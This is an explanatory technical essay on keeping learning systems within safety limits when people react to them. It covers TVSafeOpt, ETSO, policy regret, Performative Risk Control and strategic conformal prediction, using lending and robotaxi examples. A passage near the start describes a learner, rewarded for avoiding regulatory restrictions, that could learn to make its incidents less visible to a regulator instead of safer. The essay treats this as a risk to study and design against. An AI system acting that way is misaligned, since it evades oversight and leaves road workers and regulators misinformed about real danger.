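If the regulator was enforcing a fixed standard, the order shows that the system underestimated its own risk or that its list of dangerous situations was incomplete. The system should shrink its safe set, which SafeOpt never does, and lower its confidence in similar situations. The construction closure and the police manoeuvre, though they look different, are similar because in both, people had temporarily replaced the usual rules of the road. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that such situations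 expose the general weakness of driverless cars, since driving depends on social signals as well as rules. The system should also give little weight to the months in which it had permission as evidence of safety, because a regulator's silence may only mean that nobody had yet seen a failure.

If regulators may tighten a limit in response to exploration, the system needs to stay far enough inside the current limit to comply with a stricter one. It also needs a fallback that would remain lawful after a restriction, as surface streets did for Waymo. It has to watch the total number of incidents as well as the rate per trip. Expanding in phases, with time for the regulator to respond, would help.

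The danger of this second approach is that a system that predicts how a regulator will react can keep its permission either by causing fewer incidents or by making them harder to see. Suppose a fleet enters closed lanes ten times a month and the regulator learns of five of them. To reduce that number, the company could improve its software or route its cars away from closures where police are present.

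| Option | Incidents a month | Share the regulator hears about | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Better software | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Avoid closures with police | 10 | 10% | 1 |

A learner rewarded for avoiding restrictions would choose the last option, which protects nobody. It could learn to do this just from records in which restrictions tend to follow incidents near police cars, without any concept of deception.

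Companies sometimes should anticipate regulators. Penalties deter dangerous conduct only because people expect them, and fear of losing a permit can lead a company to fix a fault. Waymo's decision to leave the freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the California order did not apply, could reflect either new information about its cars or a wish to forestall other regulators. Either way, the result for road workers is the same. Anticipating regulators becomes a problem when the predicted reaction depends on what the regulator sees and the learner can influence what it sees.

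Companies have a good deal of influence over the information regulators receive. Since January 2026, California police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. They leave the notice in the car, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The Assembly paper points out that it is unclear how the police could check that the company has done so. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had paused a video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human operator. The 2026 rules keep misrepresentation of safety as a ground for immediate suspension.

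Regulators can also create bad incentives through what they count. California used to require companies to report every time a test car left autonomous mode, even as a precaution, so a company that wanted a good record had a reason to intervene less often. The new rules require reports of system failures instead, and the *Final Statement of Reasons* says the data should reflect real performance problems, not "conservative safety practices". Another rule may discourage companies from disclosing problems, because the DMV can immediately suspend cars whose driving software is under an open federal recall. Waymo's recalls in November covered its whole fleet, but its cars kept operating on surface streets.

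A designer can reduce the danger by keeping the two conditions separate. People work out with the regulator what is permitted and give the system a fixed list that it cannot influence. The system is scored on physical risk, including incidents that nobody outside the company would have noticed. This removes the direct reward for hiding failures, but the company can reintroduce it by accident. If it tries several versions of its software and keeps the ones that attract the fewest complaints, it may select for less visible failures as well as safer driving. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations, where choosing among learners produced behaviour that ordinary training had not.

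## Do methods for limits that change over time solve the problem?

Borrowers, drivers and regulators all change the limit between safe and unsafe actions over time. Engineers have methods for limits that change for other reasons, such as machine wear or shifting demand. Some assume that the limit changes slowly, at a known rate, while others allow it to change arbitrarily from one round to the next. If either kind also covered reactions to the AI, a separate theory would be unnecessary.

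### Letting old evidence expire

TVSafeOpt, from *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024), adapts SafeOpt to limits that drift. Its Gaussian process takes account of time, so a measurement counts for less as it ages. The user also supplies a number L for each time step, the most that the value of any decision can change during that step. Before combining a new confidence interval with the earlier ones, the algorithm widens the earlier result by L on both sides. It subtracts L again when it tests which decisions are safe, so a decision x′ passes only if some x in the previous safe set satisfies

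ℓ(x) − K·d(x, x′) − L ≥ h.

In the earlier example of a bank with a 95% limit, a lower bound of 97% at a cut-off of 700 let SafeOpt certify every cut-off down to 680. SafeOpt never withdraws a cut-off. Suppose the repayment rate can also drift by 0.2 percentage points a month. If the bank learns nothing new, TVSafeOpt certifies cut-offs only down to 684 after one month and 692 after five. After ten months, it no longer certifies even 700. New measurements can restore the safe set, but if the set ever becomes empty, TVSafeOpt stops.

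Li and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every decision in the safe set meets the limit at every time step. They guarantee a nearly optimal decision only if the problem stops changing for long enough.

In one simulation, the safe region moved back and forth, so the starting decision was sometimes unsafe. SafeOpt kept classifying that decision as safe, while TVSafeOpt removed it from its safe set when necessary. In a second simulation, three gas compressors shared a changing load. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe decisions than SafeOpt's, but covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region. TVSafeOpt's total shortfall from the best achievable performance was 74.9% larger.

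The theorem guarantees no unsafe decisions, with high probability, yet the reduction was only 73.9%. One likely reason is that L is hard to estimate in practice. Li and colleagues describe a practical version that does not use L or K and certifies any decision whose lower confidence bound meets the limit, but the proof does not cover that version. Also, the safe region in both simulations moved on a schedule that did not depend on the algorithm's choices.

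A learner performs worse under drift that never stops, even when safety is not at issue. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) bounds the average shortfall by roughly the fourth root of the drift rate for one common kind of Gaussian process, so halving the bound would require drift 16 times slower.

### Starting again when the data disagree

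TVSafeOpt treats old data as less reliable whether or not anything has changed. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2024) presents ETSO, an algorithm that keeps old data until a measurement conflicts with it. ETSO runs SafeOpt and compares each result with the model's prediction. If noise and the model's own uncertainty can't explain the gap, ETSO discards its data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again.

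One experiment compared ETSO with SafeOpt for tuning a small drone's controller, then changed how the drone responded to commands. In simulation, a version of SafeOpt that never stopped exploring crashed in all 50 runs, and ETSO crashed in none. A version of SafeOpt that stopped exploring after 15 rounds did not crash either, so much of the danger came from continuing to explore with an outdated safe set. On real drones, after a larger change, each version of SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs, and ETSO in none.

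ETSO's trigger would help the bank whose repayment rate fell from 97% to 93%, because it would detect the conflict that SafeOpt averages away. But ETSO's safety proof requires that the system stay in one condition for a minimum time, that the trigger detect every change that matters, that the decision in use when a change occurs not cause a failure, and that a backup be safe in every condition. Borrowers' reactions put all four requirements in doubt. Each new lending rule can set off another change before the last one has finished. If borrowers adjust gradually, there may be no month whose result is surprising enough to activate the trigger. And the lender's fallback of 0.4, as shown earlier, breaks the limit while borrowers are still used to 0.8.

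Restarting can also repeat the mistake, as it did for the lender with strongly reacting borrowers that kept alternating between 0.8 and 0.

### Forecasting the next change

A system could instead prepare for changes before they happen. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) does this for simulated driving. At the start of each episode, the system uses a short stretch of driving to infer conditions such as traffic density and how aggressively others drive. It forecasts the conditions of later episodes, with a margin for error, and predicts how much clearance the car will have. A filter then rejects any manoeuvre that could leave too little clearance under any plausible conditions. If no manoeuvre passes, the car does something cautious, such as braking in its lane.

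On a merging road where conditions had a 30% chance of changing after each episode, cars without the safety system collided in 17.52% of cases. A fixed safety rule reduced this to 6.72%, and the full method reduced it to 0.21%. This suggests that most of the further reduction came from adapting the rule.

The method assumes that conditions stay constant within an episode and then change in a predictable pattern. Other drivers' aggression is one of these conditions, but in the simulation the car's own behaviour does not increase it. This leaves out the effect that Zhang and colleagues studied, in which drivers learn to push ahead of a car because it yields. A forecaster trained while the car drove one way could be wrong as soon as the car drove differently.

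### When the learner sets the speed of change

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) classifies changes caused by a model as a special case of concept drift, in which the distribution of data changes over time. It also notes that the same data can contain both model-caused changes and other drift. The classification is reasonable, but it does not mean that a guarantee for drift covers changes caused by the model. TVSafeOpt's guarantee requires knowing how fast the limit can move, and when people react to the learner, that speed depends on what the learner does next.

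Suppose again that a lender's default rate is R(a′, a) = 0.10a + 0.06a′, where a′ is the level borrowers are used to. The lender has kept its level constant for years and has never seen the default rate change by more than 0.002 in a month, so it sets L to 0.002. If it then raises its level by 0.2 and borrowers adjust within a month, their reaction adds 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012 to the default rate, six times L. A step of 0.4 would add 0.024. The lender's data were accurate, but they covered only the drift that occurs while its level stays constant.

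The lender could choose an L large enough for any step it might take. Its level can change by at most 1, so L would have to be 0.06. If the lender knows the current default rate at every level and adds 0.06 to each before comparing it with the limit of 0.08, it can choose a level of 0.2 at first. After borrowers have adjusted to 0.2, it can choose a level of only 0.08, and after further adjustments it settles at 0.125, a quarter of the real boundary. The lender adds the full 0.06 even when it moves by 0.01 or not at all.

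The allowance of 0.002 would be valid if the lender never moved by more than about 0.033 a month. But this restricts the lender, and calculating the limit requires the reaction coefficient of 0.06, which cannot be estimated from data gathered at a constant level. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) discusses how people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to a deployed policy, and adds that stronger policies may cause larger shifts. An allowance that was once sufficient may therefore become too small as the learner improves. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes intervening when the forecast change is faster than the system can adapt. When a population is reacting to the system, the simplest intervention may be for the system to slow itself down.

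Discounting data by age causes a different error. Suppose the lender spent last year at 0.4 and this year at 0.8, and now returns to 0.4. The default rate will start at 0.088, which the lender can estimate from this year's data, and settle at 0.064, which it can estimate from last year's. A lender that weights data by age alone will trust this year's more, although last year's give the better forecast for most of the coming year if borrowers adjust within a few months. The lender needs to record which rule borrowers were used to when it collected each measurement.

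### If the limit may change arbitrarily

Since no rate can be fixed in advance, a designer might look for a method that works however the limit changes. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that no such method can do everything one would want.

In their model, a learner chooses an action in each round, receives a reward and incurs a penalty. The average penalty must stay within a limit in the long run. The learner is compared with the fixed choice, possibly a random mixture of actions, that would have earned the most reward over the same rounds while meeting the limit on average. Regret is the reward this choice would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. A learner does well if its average regret and average violation of the limit both shrink to zero.

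Their counterexample has two actions and can be restated as a lending problem. Each month, a lender chooses whether to lend freely or strictly before knowing whether the month will be calm or bad. The lender's average penalty must be at most 0.

| Lender's choice | Calm month | Bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Lend freely | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Lend strictly | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

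Suppose the first 100 months are all bad, and the lender lends freely in 75 of them and strictly in 25. Its average penalty is 0.5, well over the limit. The next 100 months are calm, and it lends freely in all of them. Over the 200 months, it has met the limit and earned an average reward of 0.75. But because half the months were bad and half were calm, lending freely throughout would also have met the limit and earned an average reward of 1, so the lender's average regret is 0.25.

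The lender had reason to hold back because it could not predict the calm months. If it had lent freely and the bad months had continued, its average penalty would have stayed at 1. Mannor and colleagues construct an opponent that exploits this dilemma. It sends bad months until the lender has lent freely in at most three quarters of all months so far, then sends an equal number of calm months, and repeats the cycle. If the lender never holds back that much, the bad months continue and it breaks the limit permanently. Otherwise, it earns an average of at most 7/8 by the end of each cycle, when the best fixed choice would have earned 1. So no algorithm can guarantee that both averages shrink to zero.

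### What a learner can still guarantee

Mannor and colleagues also worked out how much reward a learner can guarantee while meeting the limit on average. In this example, the guaranteed reward is 1 − q, where q is the share of bad months. If half the months are bad, the lender can guarantee an average reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for the best fixed choice. No higher guarantee is possible with a single limit.

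Later research usually promises a fraction of the best reward. Suppose that rewards are never negative, that penalties run from −1 to 1, and that some cautious strategy has a penalty of at most −ρ in every round. A learner could follow this strategy with probability 1/(1 + ρ) and the best fixed strategy with probability ρ/(1 + ρ). Even if the second strategy incurs the worst possible penalty of 1, the expected penalty is at most

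−ρ/(1 + ρ) + ρ/(1 + ρ) = 0.

The mixture is safe on average in every round and earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward. The guaranteed fraction is only a fifth if ρ is 0.25, and only a half even if the cautious strategy has the largest possible margin. A learner does not know the best strategy in advance, but algorithms can still do about as well as the mixture in the long run.

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback*, achieve this fraction in constrained Markov decision processes where the learner sees only the results of its own actions. The total violation over T episodes grows roughly as √T, so the average violation per episode approaches zero. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, keep the violation this low even if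 no strategy meets the limit with room to spare. They also compare the learner's reward with a fraction of what it could have earned without any limit, using a stricter definition of ρ. If ρ is zero, the fraction is also zero and there is no useful guarantee on reward.

For arbitrary limits, both of these results count violation as a running total in which safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. A lender with a default rate of 0.12 for half the time and 0.04 for the other half would average 0.08. That may be acceptable for a bank's losses, but a hospital cannot make up for harming patients one month by being more careful the next. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) prevents this cancellation by counting only the amount over the limit in each round. It compares the learner's performance with that of the best fixed choice that would have been safe in every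 round, a less demanding benchmark than Mannor and colleagues used. A total that grows as √T still allows violations along the way, so this guarantee, like the others, does not provide anytime safety. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, enough for 100 rounds at the worst possible penalty.

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, offer a middle course. Their measure, C, is the total departure of the limits from a fixed set, summed over all rounds. If the learner can see afterwards what every action would have led to, its regret and its violation, counted without cancellation, both grow roughly as √T + C. With 10,000 rounds and C = 50, each is about 150 in total, or 0.015 per round, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the learner sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, the bound on regret rises to √T + C√T, or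 about 0.51 per round. A real lender is closer to this second case, since it doesn't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

C measures how much the limits changed from any cause, including reactions. A lender that changes its level once, early on, adds little to C because borrowers soon settle. But if it keeps alternating between two levels, its borrowers keep changing too, so C grows in proportion to T and the guarantee becomes empty. In the theorem, C is a property of the environment, but as with L, the lender's own behaviour determines it.

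### Why ordinary regret overlooks reactions

The opponent in Mannor and colleagues' proof reacts to the lender. It sends calm months only after the lender has held back, so a lender that always lent freely would have faced only bad months. But the benchmark is calculated as what a different choice would have earned if the months had stayed the same, so it includes earnings from lending freely in calm months that would never have come.

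This remains a common way to measure performance. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026), for example, lets an opponent choose each limit after seeing the learner's action, but evaluates alternative actions against the limits set in response to the learner's actual actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, objected that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the learner acts differently but people still react to what it really did. They proposed measuring policy regret instead, which is the learner's loss minus the loss it would have suffered by following the best fixed choice from the start, including the effects of the reactions that choice would have provoked.

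Suppose a lender can lend strictly or loosely, and its loss each month depends on what borrowers got used to the month before.

| Borrowers are used to | Loss if the lender is strict | Loss if the lender is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict lending | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Loose lending | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In any month, the lender loses 0.1 less by lending loosely than by lending strictly, whatever borrowers are used to. Suppose borrowers start out used to strict lending and the lender is loose for 100 months. It loses 0.2 in the first month and 0.7 in each of the others, 69.5 in total. Ordinary regret compares this with strict lending to the same borrowers, assuming they would still be used to loose lending from the second month on. Strict lending would then have lost 79.5, which is more than loose lending lost, so the lender's ordinary regret is zero. But if the lender had been strict throughout, borrowers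 would have stayed used to strict lending, and it would have lost only 30. Its policy regret is therefore 39.5, and it grows by 0.4 with every further month of loose lending.

In two-argument risk notation, ordinary regret compares R(a′, a) with R(a′, b), while policy regret compares R(a′, a) with R(b, b). Loose lending is performatively stable because the lender cannot reduce its loss by changing policy among borrowers used to loose lending. Strict lending, however, is performatively optimal. An algorithm can therefore have no ordinary regret and still settle on loose lending, the worse policy.

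Low policy regret is harder to achieve. Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee that its average policy regret shrinks to zero if people may remember all its past actions. In their example, the first action determines all later losses, so a learner that chooses badly can never recover. A regulator that permanently revoked a permit after one mistake would have the same effect.

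If people remember only the last m rounds, the learner can keep each action in place for a block of more than m rounds and use the block's average result as a single measurement. Habits formed under the previous action distort the first m rounds of each block, but the rest show the new action's effects. With a fixed number of actions, this method keeps policy regret over T rounds to about T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. For 10,000 rounds, these are roughly 464 and 100, ignoring constant factors. The method generalizes the advice to wait until borrowers have adjusted. It does not make the trials safe, because the learner still has to try the bad actions to discover that they are bad.

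*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows people to remember everything but limits the total shift in losses that the learner's past can cause to about √T. The lender in the example would exceed this limit because borrowers used to loose lending raise its loss by 0.5 in every month after the first, so the total shift grows in proportion to T.

Aiming for low ordinary regret can even make policy regret worse. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which repeating the same action for a third time or more earns ½, and switching after two identical actions earns 1. After two different actions, the next round earns nothing. Repeating one action is best in the long run, but it has high ordinary regret because it always appears that switching would have earned 1. Any strategy with low ordinary regret must earn very little. The paper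 also shows that the conflict disappears if both sides pursue their own interests using learning rules that change only gradually in response to new information. This is encouraging for lending, since borrowers want loans and have no reason to maximise the lender's regret. But the result concerns rewards, not safety limits, and nobody can be sure that borrowers follow such rules.

### Between a known rate and an unrestricted opponent

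A model of slow drift is too optimistic about a reacting population if it takes its rate of drift from a quiet period. The lender's allowance of 0.002 was accurate until the lender acted on it. A model of arbitrary change is too pessimistic, because it guards against borrowers who might become reckless just after the lender relaxes its rule and careful just after the lender tightens it, in whatever order would hurt the lender most. With that protection, the lender has to settle for a fraction of the best reward and still gets no assurance about any particular month.

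Real reactions can be strong enough to defeat any method, but many are more regular. If the lender's borrowers respond to the same rule in the same way each time, a default rate of 0.064 after full adjustment to a level of 0.4 will recur whenever the lender returns to that level and borrowers fully adjust again. A method for drift would stop using this evidence after a while, and a method for arbitrary change could not rely on it at all.

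## Can every deployment be kept safe when the reaction is bounded?

In the earlier examples, the lender broke its limit because it left no margin for borrowers' reactions. Performative Risk Control (Li et al., 2025) reserves that margin before every change. The method requires only an upper bound, γ, on how much people's reaction to a one-unit change in the rule can change any given policy's expected loss, not a model of what people will do. With this bound, it provides anytime safety.

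### How the method works

Li and colleagues use a threshold that rises as the rule gets stricter, but the steps below use the lender's level a, which rises as the rule gets looser.

1. *Choose the settings.* The user sets the limit α, the acceptable probability of failure δ, and a tolerance Δα for how far below the limit the final risk may be. The user also chooses a guard coefficient τ.
2. *Start where the loss is zero.* For a lender, this means approving nobody automatically.
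3. *Collect data.* The system deploys the current level a′ and records n cases from people who have adjusted to it.
4. *Test looser levels.* For each looser level a, it adds three numbers: the loss that a would have had on those cases, a sampling margin c, and the guard term τ(a − a′).
5. *Move.* It adopts the loosest level at which the total is no more than α. If no looser level passes, it stays where it is.
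6. *Stop or repeat.* If the move was smaller than a minimum step, the system stops and keeps the new level. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

The sampling margin accounts for random error in the data, and the guard term accounts for the reaction to the move. The guard term grows with the size of the move, so a large relaxation must leave much more room for the reaction than a small one.

The safety proof is short. Suppose the system moves from a′ to a. Then

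R(a, a) ≤ R(a′, a) + γ(a − a′)

≤ measured loss + c + γ(a − a′)

≤ α − τ(a − a′) + γ(a − a′)

≤ α.

The first line uses the bound on the reaction. The second holds with probability at least 1 − δ/T, where T is the largest number of rounds the method could need. The third follows from the test in step 4, and the last requires τ to be at least γ. Since the starting level is safe and there are at most T rounds, the probability that any deployment breaks the limit is at most δ.

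The same argument shows that R(a′, a) is also within the limit, so the new level is safe both before and after people react. If borrowers change their habits one at a time, the risk during the change is an average of the risks before and after it, so it is also within the limit.

A method could meet any limit by never moving, so Li and colleagues also prove that the final risk is at least α − Δα. This determines the minimum step:

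minimum step = (Δα − 2c) / 2τ.

When the method stops, it may have reserved up to c for sampling error that did not occur, and the measured loss may have been too high by another c. It may also have reserved τ times the last step for a harmful reaction when the actual reaction lowered the risk by that amount. These amounts add up to the whole tolerance, Δα.

The method has to fix T and the minimum step together before it starts, because a smaller step allows more rounds, and more rounds require a wider sampling margin. If no combination works, which can easily happen with too little data, the method returns the zero-loss level. By the normal approximation, a lender with a limit of 0.08, a guard coefficient of 0.10 and a δ of 0.1 would need about 10,000 outcomes per round to finish within 0.02 of the limit, and about 44,000 to finish within 0.01.

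### The lender with a guard

Suppose again that R(a′, a) = 0.10a + 0.06a′, that the limit is 0.08, and that there is no sampling error. The sensitivity γ is 0.06. With τ = 0.10, the lender looks for the largest a that satisfies

0.10a + 0.06a′ + 0.10(a − a′) ≤ 0.08,

which gives a(next) = 0.4 + 0.2a′. Starting from 0, it chooses 0.4, then 0.48, then 0.496. The default rates after borrowers adjust are 0.064, 0.077 and 0.079, so every deployment is safe, and the levels approach the real boundary of 0.5 from below. With a tolerance of 0.004, the minimum step is 0.02, so the lender stops at 0.496.

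With τ = 0.03, half the true sensitivity, the lender's first choice is about 0.615. Once borrowers adjust, the default rate rises to 0.098, well above the limit. Fresh data would show the violation, but the method as written can only loosen the rule or leave it alone, so the lender would stop at 0.615. Recalibrating without any guard also broke the limit, but at least it converged to 0.5. A practical version should let the lender tighten its rule when the data show a violation.

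| Guard coefficient τ | First level chosen | Default rate after borrowers adjust | Deployments needed to come within 0.01 of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.615 | 0.098 | Stays above the boundary |
| 0.06 | 0.500 | 0.080 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.064 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.133 | 0.021 | 13 |
| 1.00 | 0.073 | 0.012 | 25 |

If the lender knew the sensitivity exactly, it could go straight to the boundary, but overestimating the sensitivity slows it down. If borrowers take six months to adjust, the lender gets close to the boundary in a year and a half with a coefficient of 0.10, but takes more than 12 years with a coefficient of 1.

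The guard also works when the reaction is stronger than the direct effect of the lender's choice. With a reaction coefficient of 0.12, the unguarded lender alternated between 0.8 and 0 forever. With τ = 0.15, the guarded lender would choose 0.32, then 0.358, then 0.363, approaching the boundary of about 0.364 without crossing it. If the reaction lowers the risk, the guard only delays the lender. With a reaction coefficient of −0.02 and τ = 0.10, the lender moves to 0.4, 0.64 and 0.784, and approaches 1, because each round of data includes the benefit of the last reaction.

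### The credit experiments

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of about 150,000 borrowers. A model estimates each applicant's probability of falling seriously behind on payments. The system accepts low-risk applicants automatically and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The loss is the share of all applicants who are accepted automatically and then fall seriously behind.

The researchers simulated the applicants' reaction. Anyone who could get accepted by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so, without becoming any more likely to repay. The researchers removed most of the reliable borrowers from the data, so that about 43% of the remaining applicants had fallen behind, and set the limit at 0.3. Each round used 2,000 cases, with δ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.082. The researchers calculated that γ was at most 1.38.

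They plotted 1,000 trajectories with τ = 1, each using a different random split of the data. Risk stayed within the limit both just after each change and after the simulated reaction. The final risk also met the limit for the values of τ they tried above 1.38, as the theorem predicts, and for τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.8. Somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, the share of runs that ended outside the target range rose above the permitted 10%.

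Success below γ does not mean a designer can safely choose a smaller guard. The 1.38 figure is a worst case over all thresholds, and Li and colleagues suggest the true value may be between 0.2 and 0.5. The sampling margin, roughly 0.035 here, can also offset some of the reaction. A bank with 100 times as much data would have a margin a tenth as wide and lose most of this accidental protection.

A further experiment limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, a measure of tail risk. It used data in which only 6.4% of borrowers fell behind, and assigned each of them a random cost between 0 and 1. The sensitivity was lower, at most 0.205, but the guard had to be at least ten times that bound, or 2.05, because the extra losses from a reaction may all fall in the worst tenth of cases, where each counts ten times as much as in the overall average. With 10,000 cases per round, a limit of 0.25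 and a tolerance of 0.12, every trajectory ended within the target range.

### Where does the bound come from?

The theorem requires the designer to choose τ before the first relaxation, but people reveal how strongly they react only after the rule changes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that γ is typically unknown. They suggest using domain knowledge to estimate its likely range, then choosing a high enough τ.

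Their experiment shows how much that domain knowledge has to include. They obtained 1.38 by multiplying the share of applicants who fell behind, 0.432, by the highest density of predicted risk among those applicants, 3.20. A bank could get both numbers from its records. But the multiplication gives a valid bound only because the researchers wrote the reaction rule themselves. Under that rule, when the cut-off is loosened by 0.01, the only additional applicants who can reach it are those in the next 0.01 of the risk scale. If easier approval also led applicants to lower their predicted risk by 0.4 instead of 0.3, the true sensitivity could be higher than 1.38.

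The lending formula from Mahrous and Di Pietro, L = λB, has a similar gap. A bank can estimate B, the density of applicants near the cut-off, from past applications. But comparing borrowers with rejected applicants doesn't isolate λ, the effect of a loan on a person's probability of default, because the two groups differed before anyone received a loan.

Researchers can measure some reactions before relying on a rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in which an app recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. The researchers offered randomly assigned payments for changing particular habits, such as making more calls, and estimated how hard each habit was to change. They then paid people if the app classified them as, for example, high earners.

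An expert might have guessed that outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts easier than calls. But measuring the differences took an experiment, and τ depends on their size. When participants learned how the rules worked, standard rules lost about 23% of their predictive performance, compared with about 8% for rules designed using these measurements. The study covers gaming, so it doesn't estimate how a loan or a diagnosis changes the person who receives it.

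γ may also be infinite. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that if everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly, people either move exactly to the cut-off or don't move at all. Suppose many applicants raise their credit scores to exactly 620. A cut-off of 621 would reject them all at first, but accept many of them once they had adjusted to it. As with a regulator's ban, no finite γ covers such a jump. The theorem behind Performative Risk Control assumes a finite γ for every pair of thresholds, so it does not apply here. The method might still be safe, because it only loosens the rule, and a looser cut-off would accept the whole group immediately.

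Real data usually look smoother. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, which show no jump at 620 even though lenders commonly used that cut-off for prime loans. This evidence is limited, since lenders may use different cut-offs and consider other information. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. School exit exams in New York showed jumps at the pass marks because teachers raised scores that fell just short, but the jumps disappeared after the state changed how teachers graded the exams. These cases suggest that a finite bound is more plausible when many people respond with limited knowledge and control than when a few insiders can set the result exactly.

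Domain knowledge is therefore a useful but incomplete answer. The method needs only an upper bound on γ, which is easier to defend than an exact estimate. The lending table shows that a bound several times too high slows the lender down without affecting safety. But if experts can say only that γ is somewhere between 0.03 and 1, the lender must either accept 25 rounds or risk breaking the limit. A pilot could narrow the range, but it is also a deployment and would itself have to be kept safe.

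### What else the guarantee assumes

**The guard assumes that people have fully adjusted before the system collects data.** It covers their reaction to the system's next move, but not an unfinished reaction to the last one, so a lender that measures defaults too early can still break its limit.

**Nothing else changes.** The data must depend only on the threshold. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that the model rarely causes all of a real change, and combines a reaction to the model with an outside shift. The guard offers little protection against outside shifts, especially near the end, when the steps are small. At a threshold of 0.496, the lender's default rate is only 0.0006 below the limit, so a recession that raised it by 0.001 would push it over. The lender would need a separate allowance for drift, like the one in TVSafeOpt.

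**The system has data on everyone's outcome.** To estimate the loss at a looser level, the lender needs to know whether applicants it currently rejects would repay. At the zero-loss start, it has no automatically approved loans to learn from. The lending example avoids this problem by assuming that credit-bureau records provide this information.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a model retrained only on accepted applicants can be as far from the correct model as the permitted range allows, even if nobody reacts. To correct this, they state a range for each rejected applicant's probability of repaying and train against roughly the worst case in that range. In a simulated lending problem, this performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. They aim for a stable model rather than one that stays within a safety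 limit, but Performative Risk Control could use a similar worst-case estimate in step 4. The lender would then move more slowly at first, when it knows least about the people it rejects.

**There is one threshold, and loosening it never lowers anyone's loss.** The loss must also change continuously with the threshold, although Li and colleagues say they could extend the theory to limited jumps. These assumptions suit a count of bad approvals among all applicants better than a default rate per loan, because loosening the rule could bring in enough good borrowers to lower the rate. They also exclude the driverless car from the earlier example, whose crash risk rises and then falls as it yields less often. The car also has no zero-loss policy to start from, but that matters less because the proof works from any starting point that the designer knows to be safe once people have adjusted to it.

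### Protecting against a list of manipulations

A designer may know what people can do to fool a model but not how strongly they will react to each change in it. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) presents a method for this situation. It builds on conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

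Ordinary conformal prediction scores how poorly an answer fits a case. It scores the true answer in each of a set of past cases, then finds a cut-off that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new case, the prediction includes every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. This works if new cases resemble the old ones, but people who know the model can make the true answer look like a poor fit.

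Csillag and colleagues change one step. The designer lists the manipulations people might use, and the method replaces each past score with the highest score any of those manipulations could produce. Suppose a college predicts which students will drop out. One student's honest record gives "drops out" a score of 0.3, but attending a few extra tutorials would raise that score to 0.7. If the student did drop out, the method uses 0.7. Higher scores lead to a higher cut-off, so the sets include more answers and a manipulation is less likely to exclude the true one. Csillag and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90%, the set contains the true answer whichever manipulation on the list the person uses.

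The list can come from a model of what people gain and what they give up to make each change, in which case it ranges from no manipulation to perfectly calculated manipulation. It can also come from a simulator in which, for example, simulated people try several small changes to their data, keep the most useful one, and repeat this up to a fixed number of times. Either way, the method needs only past data, so it doesn't have to deploy anything to learn how people react.

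In the main tests, which used data on student dropout, spam and online shopping, the target was to include the true answer in 90% of cases. Under simulated manipulation, ordinary conformal prediction did so in only 15% to 76% of cases, and the strategic version in 87% to 92%. However, the strategic version's predictions were less informative. In the spam test, the average set grew by as much as 1.06 answers, and a set that contains both possible answers, "spam" and "not spam", gives the user no information. Training the underlying model to expect manipulation reduced the growth to between 0.38 and 0.53 answers.

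The guarantee weakens if the designer's list omits the real manipulation. Csillag and colleagues prove that the probability of including the true answer falls by no more than the distance between the real manipulation and the closest one on the list, averaged over people. If the list contains only exact, predictable manipulations, even a slight error can make this distance 1 and the bound useless, so they recommend including some randomness in the listed manipulations. In one experiment, they varied how much effort people put into fooling the model. The method remained reliable when people tried less hard than the designer expected. It generally failed when people tried harder, unless the designer had already allowed for so much effort that more would make little difference.

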